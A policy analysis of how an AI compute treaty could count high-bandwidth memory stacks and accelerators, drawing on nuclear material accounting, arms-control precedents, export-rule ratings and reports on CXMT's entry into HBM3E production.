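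The rule is a useful model, but it covers only memory with a bandwidth below 3.3 GB a second per square millimetre. For a stack with the base-die area that Lee and colleagues measured, about 106 square millimetres, the limit is about 350 GB a second, which excludes even HBM2E, at 460. The 1 percent tolerance is also a poor fit for packaging. Epoch assumes that 3 percent of memory is lost when packages fail, so an honest plant could trigger the red flag on every batch. Yet a plant could also keep 10,000 stacks from a shipment of a million, enough for 1,250 accelerators, without triggering it.

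Inspectors next check a random sample of the stored stacks against the records. If 1 percent of the stacks in a warehouse were missing or fake, a sample of 299 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time, whether the warehouse held a hundred thousand stacks or five million. Detecting a shortfall of 0.1 percent with the same probability would take a sample of about 3,000.

The sample is useful only if inspectors check more than labels. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme, as Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, involved showing inspectors dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors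 check the identity of the people they meet, test whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering on the labels. For HBM, testing whether the equipment works would mean putting sampled stacks on a tester.

Inspectors or instruments at the exits check for unrecorded goods. Finally, the inspectorate adds production to the opening stock, subtracts shipments and losses, and compares the result with the stock on hand.

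### What the maker has to reveal

| Step | What inspectors need | What the maker can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Declare sites, machines and stocks | Location of HBM lines, number and type of bonders, stocks on hand | Process recipes and machine settings |
| Identify stacks at final test | Stacks passed and failed, generation, height, gigabits per die | Detailed test results |
| Record transfers | Quantity, date and receiving plant | Price and the name of the chip designer |
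| Audit stocks | Access to warehouses and inventory records | Access to production lines |
| Watch the exits | Sight of everything that leaves | Activity inside the plant |
| Reconcile | Total losses and scrap | Causes of the losses |

Customer orders are fairly easy to protect. TSMC packages accelerators for several designers, so a record that 100,000 stacks went to TSMC does not show whether Nvidia or AMD ordered them. The inspectorate could give each designer a code and keep the key under seal unless it had to investigate a discrepancy.

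Stacking yield is harder to keep confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has a partial solution. A state can ask it to draw a special accounting area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, and the agency then measures what enters and leaves. A memory maker could put its stacking line inside such an area and keep visitors away from its bonders. But inspectors could still calculate the stacking yield by dividing the number of good stacks coming out by the number of base dies going in.

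A maker can keep its front-end yield secret if the count starts with good dies instead of wafers. The maker could then remove good dies before the count began, but to turn them into stacks it would also need base dies and bonders that inspectors did not know about.

To keep the stacking yield confidential, the maker and the inspectorate could agree on a simple program that takes in the counts and outputs only the discrepancy. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement for AI training, in which a data centre that both sides trust would rerun a declared job and report only whether the declaration was correct, though they expect that trust to be hard to establish. Adding up inventory figures takes only an ordinary computer, which both sides could examine in full much more easily than a data centre full of accelerators. Inspectors would still need to see the underlying figures when the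 program reported a discrepancy.

Published totals can reveal secrets too. If the inspectorate announced the combined output of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, each company could subtract its own output and learn how much its two rivals had made together. Publishing the total a year late would reduce the harm, since yields and market shares change quickly.

### What existing proposals ask for

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers production. It lists the steps to be monitored, from the fabrication of HBM and processor dies through testing, packaging and assembly. It leaves the monitoring methods to an annex, still to be written, which would also define which factories and hardware the article covers.

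The article is stricter about factories that inspectors cannot monitor. Where tracking is "not feasible or implemented", production of AI chips must stop until the treaty's technical body accepts the monitoring arrangements. If the annex applied this rule to memory, a maker would have to reveal its scrap figures or stop production. Makers would therefore have a strong reason to agree on a method, but a technical dispute over an inventory system could also stop a third or a half of the world's HBM supply.

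Chip-making equipment would face tighter controls than chips. Countries in the agreement could normally sell each other AI chips, with the technical body tracking each sale. Every transfer of equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, and sales to countries outside the agreement would normally be refused. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can make chips for many more, including after its government leaves the agreement.

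This rule covers transfers within a country as well as between countries. If the annex listed bonders as AI equipment, a sale from Hanmi to SK Hynix, both South Korean, would need approval from the US and Chinese governments. If it listed them as general chip equipment, members could trade them freely, and only sales to outsiders would need permission. The second listing would leave a gap, because a bonder bought to package processors could later stack memory. A machine register would close part of that gap without giving the two governments a veto over every order.

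Other proposals are no more specific about memory. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories. One of the eight, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes a global registry of computing hardware, a documented chain of custody and limits on production. It cites the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as models.

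Scher and Thiergart define chain of custody as a system in which firms document each transfer and period of storage along the supply chain. They rate physical inspection of chip factories, including inventory audits, as highly feasible and estimate that governments could set it up in less than a year. They rate tracking raw materials and component parts as moderately feasible, with a setup time of one to three years. These times assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they report low confidence in most of their ratings.

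Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are less optimistic. They rate factory inspections only medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. Scher worked on both papers, so the disagreement may come partly from their different rating scales. Barnett and colleagues give high ratings to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors and to shutting a factory down in a way others can verify. Confirming that a plant makes nothing is easier than confirming that it makes what it declares, which may be why the draft treaty falls back on a halt.

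*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls inspections of factories and storage sites "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. This assessment is not specific to HBM. It suggests that governments could send inspectors into memory factories soon, but does not include an estimate of how accurate the resulting count would be.

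### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors have a standard method for measuring that accuracy. The IAEA calculates the "material unaccounted for", or MUF, over a period between two stocktakings:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a maker starts the month with 2.0 million finished stacks, makes 2.8 million and ships 3.0 million. It should have 1.8 million left. If inspectors find 1.75 million, the MUF is 50,000 stacks.

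Whether 50,000 is alarming depends on how precise the other figures are. The IAEA therefore compares the MUF with its standard deviation, the typical size of the error from honest measurement. If the industry makes 100 million stacks a year and the uncertainty is 1 percent, one standard deviation is 1 million stacks, enough for 125,000 accelerators at eight stacks each.

Inspectors can reliably detect a diversion only if it is larger than one standard deviation. If errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they should investigate when about 1.64 million or more stacks appear to be missing. With that threshold, they will catch a diversion at least 95 percent of the time only if it is at least twice the threshold, or about 3.3 million stacks.

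| Uncertainty | One standard deviation | Diversion caught 95% of the time | Accelerators it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 stacks | 3.3 million stacks | 411,000 |
| 0.2% | 200,000 stacks | 660,000 stacks | 82,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 stacks | 33,000 stacks | 4,100 |

The IAEA expects uncertainties of 1 percent at plants that reprocess plutonium and 0.2 percent at those that enrich uranium, so the first two rows match good nuclear practice. That accuracy could reveal a large national programme, but it would not be enough to enforce the draft treaty's threshold for small clusters, which is about 36 tall HBM3E stacks.

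More frequent stocktaking makes a sudden diversion easier to detect. With 8.3 million stacks a month and the same 1 percent uncertainty, inspectors would catch a one-month diversion of about 274,000 stacks 95 percent of the time. Monthly balances also improve the annual figure if the errors are random, because random errors partly cancel out. Over twelve months, they add up to a standard deviation of about 290,000 stacks, rather than a million. Monthly balances would not remove a bias that points the same way every month, which is the kind a maker would create by hiding stacks.

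### Why scrap is the weak point

The 1 percent figure does not have to apply to finished stacks. The IAEA distinguishes material in "item form", meaning individually identifiable units such as fuel assemblies, from "bulk" material such as liquids and powders. Inspectors count items, so the MUF should be zero in an area that holds only items, and any other result indicates a problem, though possibly just a clerical one. Bulk material has to be measured, and because every measurement is slightly off, bulk plants always have some MUF.

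Finished stacks with secure identities, packed in sealed trays, count as items, so if one is missing, the records show which one. The bottom row of the table gives an idea of the accuracy this could achieve. If one record in 10,000 is wrong and the errors are all in the same direction, the standard deviation is about 10,000 stacks.

Dies are harder to classify. The IAEA counts a large number of small units, such as fuel pellets, as bulk if nobody identifies them individually. A maker already tests its dies before stacking, so it could keep a record of each one. But 100 million 12-high stacks contain 1.2 billion DRAM dies, and inspectors could not check that many identities, so they would probably have to treat loose dies as bulk.

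Scrap is even harder to account for. With the worked example's yields, 100 million good stacks require about 1.8 billion DRAM dies. About 450 million fail before stacking and another 155 million end up in 12.9 million failed stacks, so a third of the dies become scrap. The nuclear industry has the same difficulty, and the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 4 percent for scrap stores and 25 percent for waste stores. A 4 percent error in the count of failed stacks alone would be about 515,000 stacks.

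A dishonest maker could hide good stacks by reporting them as failures. Suppose the makers assemble 112.9 million stacks and 88.6 percent work, but they declare a yield of 87.6 percent. About 1.1 million good stacks, enough for 141,000 accelerators, would then be counted as scrap. The false figure would be hard to detect from the yield alone, because published yields are uncertain by far more than one percentage point.

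Hidden dies are harder for a maker to use than hidden stacks. Understating front-end yield by one percentage point would hide 18 million good dies, enough for 1.5 million stacks before stacking losses, but the maker would still need 1.5 million undeclared base dies and bonders to do the stacking. If the maker instead falsely reports that a finished stack failed its final test, it has already accounted for the base die and the bonding, so inspectors should concentrate on failed stacks.

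Under Article V of the draft treaty, broken or defective AI chips count as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission. An agreement could apply the same rule to failed stacks. The maker would have to give an identity to every stack that reached final test, including the failures, and store the failures until they were destroyed in front of inspectors. If the identity was in the base die from the start, the records would also cover stacks that broke before final test.

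Inspectors could also retest some of the failed stacks. In the example, the 1.1 million hidden good stacks would make up about 8 percent of the 14.0 million declared as scrap. Inspectors who tested 36 stacks chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one good one. The test should show whether a stack can store and return data, not whether it meets a customer's specification, because a stack that fails at Samsung's 11.7 gigabits a second might still work at the standard's 8. A buyer who could not get HBM legally would probably accept it.

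A maker could defeat the retest by replacing good stacks with dummies, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did with servers. Inspectors would therefore have to read the identity from the die itself. Some failed stacks would also need an exemption, because engineers cut them open to find out what went wrong. The maker could log these as samples and return the pieces. Exempting a few hundred a month would carry little risk, but exempting tens of thousands would again let the maker pass off good stacks as failures.

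### How well the precedents fit

Nuclear accounting is the closest precedent for the calculation. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. The IAEA has also had to work around Taiwan's political status, which would complicate HBM inspections too because TSMC makes base dies and packages accelerators there. Taiwan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its present status, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

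The IAEA calls nuclear material left in pipes and filters "hold-up" and tells operators to minimise it before a stocktaking because it is hard to measure. A wafer of half-built stacks causes a similar problem, and a memory maker could reduce the counting error by finishing the wafers in its bonders before inspectors arrive.

The analogy with nuclear safeguards fails when material goes missing. Plutonium and uranium are radioactive, so the IAEA can use radiation sensors as well as cameras. HBM emits nothing that distinguishes it from other silicon. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen AI chips to be hard to find for this reason, and loose stacks are smaller than finished accelerators. There would also be far more objects to track. If a sealed carton held 1,000 stacks, 100 million stacks a year would need 100,000 seals, about four times as many as the IAEA has in place.

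The best-known precedent for monitoring factory exits is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the treaty, describes how each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. The inspectors watched the gates around the clock, for up to 13 years, and patrolled the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant, a condition a memory maker would like.

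American inspectors went to a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, which left in a similar canister on a similar railcar. One difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. Inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and use a scanner to see inside. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile and have its canister opened.

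The Moscow Times (2015) reports that the scanner was the only part of the verification system to fall behind schedule, because it was technically complex and its details took a long time to negotiate. Opponents of the treaty in Washington used the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace. The later START treaty on long-range missiles kept inspectors at the Votkinsk gates but did not allow this kind of scanning, according to *Making the World Safer*, a history from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Inspectors could look inside any vehicle large enough to hold a missile or other item they were monitoring. If a vehicle supposedly held no such item, the host's escort had to prove it to the inspectors' satisfaction, under the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol*.

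This method is much weaker for memory because the stacks are so small. A stack with the base die that Lee and colleagues measured and a height of 775 micrometres would weigh about a fifth of a gram. At 100 million stacks a year, the world's daily output would weigh roughly 52 kilograms without its trays. The million stacks in the 1 percent example would weigh about 190 kilograms and fit in a van. START's rule about large vehicles would be useless, because every vehicle and most bags could hold a valuable quantity. A scanner would also have to distinguish HBM from the ordinary memory the same companies ship.

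The INF inspectors also had a simpler task, because the treaty banned the SS-20 completely and finding one would have proved a violation. HBM would remain legal, so inspectors would need to know how many stacks had left the factory. Exit monitoring could not produce that count by itself, but it could support the item count by checking that sealed cartons match their transfer records and opening a few at random, as with the eight canisters.

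The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for the declarations. Scher and colleagues report that its members have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. The convention also restricts listed precursors, the chemicals used to make such weapons, so it affects ordinary companies. The United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the convention to its own firms. South Korea would probably need a similar law before inspectors could demand records from SK Hynix and Samsung.

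Once a weapons plant declared for closure is destroyed, inspectors can finish their work there, but they would have to check a running HBM line for as long as the agreement lasted, while its owner changed the product every few years. A list of precursors stays accurate because the chemicals don't change, but a list that named HBM3E would have missed HBM4, so the declaration would have to define the memory by its structure and capacity.

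The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one member can demand a visit to a site in another, even if nobody has declared that site. Scher and colleagues borrow the idea for their draft treaty. A memory count would need these inspections because a material balance covers only declared plants. If a company stacked undeclared dies with undeclared bonders in a building that inspectors had never visited, the books at every declared factory could still balance.

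## Whether memory is easier to count than arithmetic

A limit on AI hardware requires counting the memory stacks or accelerators and rating each type, in gigabytes or operations per second. Counting continues for as long as the factories run, while each type needs rating only once. Even if memory is easier to rate than arithmetic, it may not be easier to count.

The American cap on H200 exports to China happens to separate counting chips from rating their arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) states that the exports' combined arithmetic rating may be at most half that of the same model shipped to American customers. Every unit of a model has the same rating, so the rating cancels out and officials only have to count units. Under a treaty covering Nvidia, Google and Huawei, officials would have to rate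 the chips because they would be adding different models together.

### Rating a chip's arithmetic

Chips are usually rated in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations they can perform in a second. In AI work, most of these are multiplications followed by an addition, and makers count each pair as two operations. A chip's rating depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each value. Chips process shorter values faster, so the same chip has a higher rating at 4 bits than at 16. Qualcomm (2025) describes converting a model to lower precision as a way to make it smaller and more efficient, if the hardware supports the shorter format.

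The rating also depends on sparsity. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and their makers may quote a speed that includes the skipped operations. A "dense" rating excludes them. Qualcomm usually gives dense ratings, but Nvidia's highest figure for its Rubin accelerator is a sparse one.

American export rules reduce all this to one number, total processing performance (TPP). The Federal Register (2024) gives the formula:

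TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and the 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits. The strictest category covers chips that score 4,800 or more. It also covers chips that score as little as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a large chip into small ones.

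The rule also uses the highest speed the maker advertises, excluding sparsity. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the rule uses the highest score.

Rubin shows how much these choices matter. The speeds below come from Nvidia's product page, except the 8-bit integer (whole number) speed, which comes from an earlier Nvidia table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. The last column is each speed, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits.

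| Type of number | Quadrillion operations a second | Trillion operations a second × bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 50 | 200,000 |
| 4-bit, dense | 35 | 140,000 |
| 8-bit floating-point | 17.5 | 140,000 |
| 16-bit | 4 | 64,000 |
| 64-bit | 0.033 | 2,100 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.25 | 2,000 |

Rubin's total processing performance (TPP) is 140,000, the highest of its dense scores across number formats. Its speeds differ between formats far more than those scores do. NVIDIA rates a data centre with 40,000 Rubins at 2,000 quintillion operations a second for sparse 4-bit work and 160 quintillion for 16-bit work. The accelerators hold about 12 million GB of memory whichever format they use.

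The choice of measure would change who falls under a treaty. The arithmetic half of the 16-H100 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the H100's dense 16-bit speed. A Rubin equals slightly more than four H100s by that measure, so an owner could have three Rubins without exceeding the limit. A Rubin equals almost nine H100s in TPP, which would allow only one, and 3.6 by memory, which would allow four.

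A maker can also change a rating without changing the chip. Nvidia's earlier table lists Rubin at 33 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, but 200 trillion for multiplying 64-bit matrices. The higher figure probably relies on software that builds each 64-bit result from faster, low-precision calculations.

All these speeds are theoretical peaks. Suppose a Rubin serves a single conversation with a model that uses 4-bit weights. Each byte it reads from memory holds two weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. At 19.2 TB a second, the chip therefore performs about 77 trillion operations a second, or 0.2 percent of its dense 4-bit peak. Operators can get much closer to the peak by serving many conversations at once, but how close depends on the model and the software. A treaty would have to use peak speed, because achieved speed depends on how the chip is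 used as well as on the chip itself.

Inspectors could check a chip's peak arithmetic performance. The January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to test every shipment to China, and allows it to do so by sampling each batch. The laboratory confirms total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth and memory capacity, among other figures. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip model's specifications since its launch.

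### A Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip

The next table compares Rubin with two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950. The figures for the 950PR come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Epoch AI reports that the 950DT uses the same compute die as the 950PR with different memory, so the table gives both the same speed. The comparison assumes that Huawei's ratings are for dense computation.

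| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Rubin | Rubin ÷ 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrillion 4-bit operations a second | 2 | 2 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Quadrillion 8-bit operations a second | 1 | 1 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| TPP | 8,000 | 8,000 | 140,000 | 17.5 |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2.25 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 12 |

The arithmetic comparison is consistent as long as both figures are dense. Using Nvidia's sparse figure would raise the ratio from 17.5 to 25. Huawei's older Ascend 910C is harder to compare because it has no 4-bit or 8-bit floating-point rating. It supports 8-bit integers, but Rubin is weakest in that format.

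A million of Huawei's 950PRs would hold as much memory as 444,000 of Nvidia's Rubins, but would have the arithmetic power of only 57,000. A treaty that limited gigabytes would therefore allow about eight times as much arithmetic power from Nvidia's chips as from Huawei's. Gigabytes don't measure bandwidth either. The 950PR has the same 128 GB as the 910C but half the bandwidth.

Published figures can also differ from the product. Huawei's Atlas 350, a card based on the 950PR, performs 1.56 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and has 112 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. That is 22 percent less arithmetic and 12.5 percent less memory than Huawei promised in the roadmap. Huawei claims that the card is 2.87 times as fast at 4 bits as Nvidia's H20, but nobody can verify this because the H20 does not support 4-bit numbers natively.

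### The case for counting memory

A gigabyte is the same amount of memory in every accelerator, whatever the precision, sparsity or software. Rubin, for example, carries eight HBM4 stacks of 36 GB each, for a total of 288 GB. An inspector who knows the stacks' type and height can usually work out the total without running the chip.

JEDEC's standards also make memory easier to count. Stacks from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are similar enough that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes a single footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres for all three. The same dataset models Nvidia's H20, H200, B200 and B300, at least four AMD accelerators, several Google ones and Amazon's Trainium2. Each chip has its own arithmetic rating, but they share a few types of memory. If a new designer entered the market with an unfamiliar chip, inspectors would already know how to count its memory.

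That designer would almost certainly need HBM too. The CSIS report *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* says that no company can make and sell an advanced AI chip without a supply of it. A limit on memory would therefore restrict every maker of advanced AI chips, including companies whose chips inspectors had never seen.

The argument is weaker for bandwidth, because the published figure for Nvidia's Rubin chip has changed. Glenn K. Lockwood's online notes on the hardware list an early figure of 13 TB a second, which must be for one Rubin rather than the whole rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave 22 TB a second at the chip's launch in January 2026, and Nvidia now gives 19.2. Eight stacks at JEDEC's standard speed would supply about 16.4. The type of stack is therefore only a rough guide to its bandwidth, while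 Rubin's capacity has stayed at 288 GB since the launch.

HBM also already has a legal definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers stacked memory that moves more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre of its area, whether or not it follows JEDEC's standards. Including non-standard memory matters because Huawei uses two proprietary kinds of HBM in its Ascend 950 chips. The Bureau measured bandwidth by area so that designers could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks. Every stack in production at the time was above the limit.

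However, the definition has a gap, because the rule divides the bandwidth of a packaged stack by the area of the package. An HBM2E stack moves 460 GB a second, so a package larger than 230 square millimetres, or a little over 15 millimetres on each side, would put it below the limit. The gap matters because Samsung memory has reportedly reached China inside simple packages. A treaty could close it by measuring the stack itself. A count in gigabytes would need the density test only to decide what counts as HBM.

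### The case for counting accelerators

Accelerators have fewer makers than high-bandwidth memory, so any advantage from having few makers is greater for accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent (range 85 to 95) of the world's capacity for the most advanced processor dies, those made with 5-nanometre or newer processes. Virtually all high-end accelerators also use TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to it at a comparable scale or yield. Memory stacks from three companies therefore go to TSMC's packaging plants, and TSMC also makes most of the processors.

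Inspectors would do better to count at the packaging plants than at the wafer factories. In 2025 the four leading American AI chip designers used only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced wafers but about 87 percent of its CoWoS capacity. Apple probably used more of TSMC's newest wafers than all four together. Inspectors counting wafers would therefore have to separate AI chips from phone chips, whereas almost all CoWoS packages are for AI chips. They would also have to count the accelerators before they leave the packaging plants, because Nvidia has more than 80 partners that support its rack design.

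With eight stacks to an accelerator, inspectors who counted accelerators instead of stacks would also have one-eighth as many identities to record and objects to seal. This saves labour but does not make the count more accurate, because a 1 percent shortfall represents the same number of accelerators in either count and takes the same size of random sample to detect.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips partly because chips are closer to what a treaty is meant to regulate, whereas a memory stack can't train a model by itself. China's 2024 stockpile had not run out a year later, so a count of memory made in 2024 would have shown how many accelerators China could build but not when it would build them. Accelerators can sit in warehouses too, as Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s did, but their owner can use them as soon as it has servers and power.

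A memory count also misses accelerators that have no HBM, even when they run beside ones that do. NVIDIA sells racks called Groq 3 LPX to run alongside Rubin, and promises that the combination will produce up to 35 times as much output per megawatt when serving very large models. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* lists an accelerator in the same platform, presumably this one, with about 500 megabytes of SRAM, which is fast memory built into the processor die. It would take 576 of these chips to hold as much as one Rubin. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights would need about 1,000 of them for the weights alone, which limits how far such chips can replace HBM.

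Other accelerators use GDDR, the memory in ordinary graphics cards. The January 2026 rule covers these chips by adding up the bandwidth of all the DRAM connected to a chip, not just HBM. A treaty could do the same for capacity, but it would then have to track graphics memory too and would lose the advantage of counting one specialised component. Counting CoWoS packages has a similar weakness, since a chip without HBM may not need that kind of packaging. Inspectors would have to count such a chip at the factory that makes its die.

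### How good the public figures are

Public figures for accelerators are at least as good as those for memory. Epoch AI estimates how many wafers of CoWoS packaging each designer used and compares its estimates with those of JP Morgan and others. Each wafer holds several accelerators.

| Designer and year | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | Difference from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | +3% |
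| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | −8% |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | −5% |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | +37% |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | +19% |

JP Morgan's and Epoch's estimates agree well for Nvidia and AMD but poorly for Google. JP Morgan's Google figures cover Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips, so they may include work for other customers such as Meta. Global Semi Research puts Google's use in 2025 at about 80,000 wafers, almost the same as Epoch's estimate.

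The closest equivalent for memory is TrendForce's estimate of each designer's share, which also agrees with Epoch's for Nvidia but less closely for AMD. The capacity figures are clearer evidence that accelerators are easier to count than memory. Analysts' estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, or 10 percent either side of the midpoint. Estimates of HBM wafers in 2026 vary more, by 18 percent either side.

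Epoch's simulations point the same way. For 2025, use exceeds supply in about 5 percent of them for HBM but almost never for CoWoS.

The number of accelerators is still uncertain when a designer keeps its chips for its own use. Nvidia sells its accelerators and reports the revenue, but Epoch has to infer Google's output from Broadcom's revenue. Epoch estimates 441,000 Google chips for the first quarter of 2026, with a 90 percent range of 261,000 to 628,000.

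Outsiders can also trace many accelerators after they are sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million, far too many to ignore in a treaty, belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

### The two counts compared

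The table covers the supply chain outside China as it stands today.

| | High-bandwidth memory | Accelerators, rated by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and sites | Three makers, with more than three sites, mostly in East Asia | One dominant company, TSMC, for both processor dies and packaging, at several plants |
| Ease of definition | Easy for capacity, harder for bandwidth | Needs rules on precision and sparsity, which TPP supplies |
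| Independent checks | Bonders, deliveries to packaging plants and, for some makers, base dies from TSMC | Memory deliveries, designers' sales, customers' records |
| Known error in public figures | 2026 capacity uncertain by about 18% either way | End-2026 packaging capacity uncertain by about 10% either way; estimates of one designer's use differ by 3% to 37% |
| What the count misses | Accelerators without HBM, and whether stored memory ever goes into an accelerator | Accelerators packaged elsewhere, and memory stored for later ones |

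Inspectors inside the plants would remove most of the error that public estimates leave in both counts, since finished stacks and finished accelerators can each be counted one by one. Accelerators would then take less work to count than stacks, because there are fewer of them and they come mainly from one company. Memory would still be easier to rate, though total processing performance (TPP) has made that advantage smaller, because once officials have agreed on the formula, rating a new chip takes only a data sheet and a laboratory test.

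However many companies make HBM, a stack's capacity is fixed when it is made and does not depend on what the processor does with it, which makes memory easier to count. But a gigabyte is a poor measure of arithmetic power, and the ratio between the two keeps changing. An H100 has a TPP of about 198 per gigabyte of memory, and a Rubin has about 486. If a treaty froze the world's total gigabytes while owners replaced H100s with Rubins, arithmetic power could grow almost 2.5-fold within the limit.

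The small number of memory makers is a feature of the market, and accelerators have the same advantage to a greater degree because their production is concentrated at TSMC. Stacks also pass from one company to another before packaging because of how the market is organized, and this lets inspectors compare a memory maker's shipments with a packager's receipts. Samsung already makes both memory and processors. If it packaged its own stacks with its own processors, inspectors would have no transfer between companies to check.

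## New memory makers in China and elsewhere

The argument for counting memory depends on HBM having only three makers, and Chinese companies are trying to join them. At the end of 2026, a count would have had to include two Chinese sources of HBM. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest DRAM maker, was starting to produce HBM3E in small quantities. Huawei was shipping accelerators with its own HBM, and nobody had publicly identified the factory that made it.

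### CXMT's first HBM3E

*China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, published by The Information on 31 August 2026, first reported that CXMT was making HBM3E. The article relied on two unnamed people, according to Yim's summary for Reuters. CXMT planned to expand production in 2027, and two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing the memory with their processors. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this stage risk production, in which a factory runs wafers before customers have approved the product and bears the loss if they reject it.

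The most detailed account, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026), cites two unnamed people who said that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Limited production was due to begin within two months. CXMT had sent customers a standard version and one with changes meant to improve the yield. In tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT did not respond to Reuters, and SK Hynix had no immediate comment on the yield attributed to it.

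Later articles add little evidence. A day after Reuters, HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) described the plan as mass production, a stronger term than Reuters used. It also split the yield into 30 percent for the front end and 70 percent for the back end. Their product, 21 percent, fits the bottom of Reuters' range. But Reuters does not give this split, and the only 70 percent figure in its article is SK Hynix's yield, so the Hungarian site may have misread it. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026), dated 7 December, describes limited production as already under way but gives no source.

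These articles give a rough yield, a start date and two possible customers, but no number of wafers or stacks. Other evidence suggests that output is small. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet. Reuters also reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

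### What CXMT tells investors

CXMT has to publish more than most Chinese chip companies because it sells shares to the public, but its filings contain little about HBM. Its listing notice gives 27 July 2026 as the first day of trading in Shanghai.

CXMT's draft prospectus of December 2025 describes a business in two families of memory: DDR, for computers and servers, and LPDDR, for phones and other portable devices. CXMT planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan for three projects to upgrade its wafer lines, improve its DRAM technology and research future DRAM. None of the project titles mentions HBM, but trade press coverage linked the offering to it, as in DIGITIMES's *CXMT seeks US$4.1bn in China's biggest 2026 IPO for DDR5, HBM*. Any money for HBM would have to come under one of these projects, and investors could not tell how much it was.

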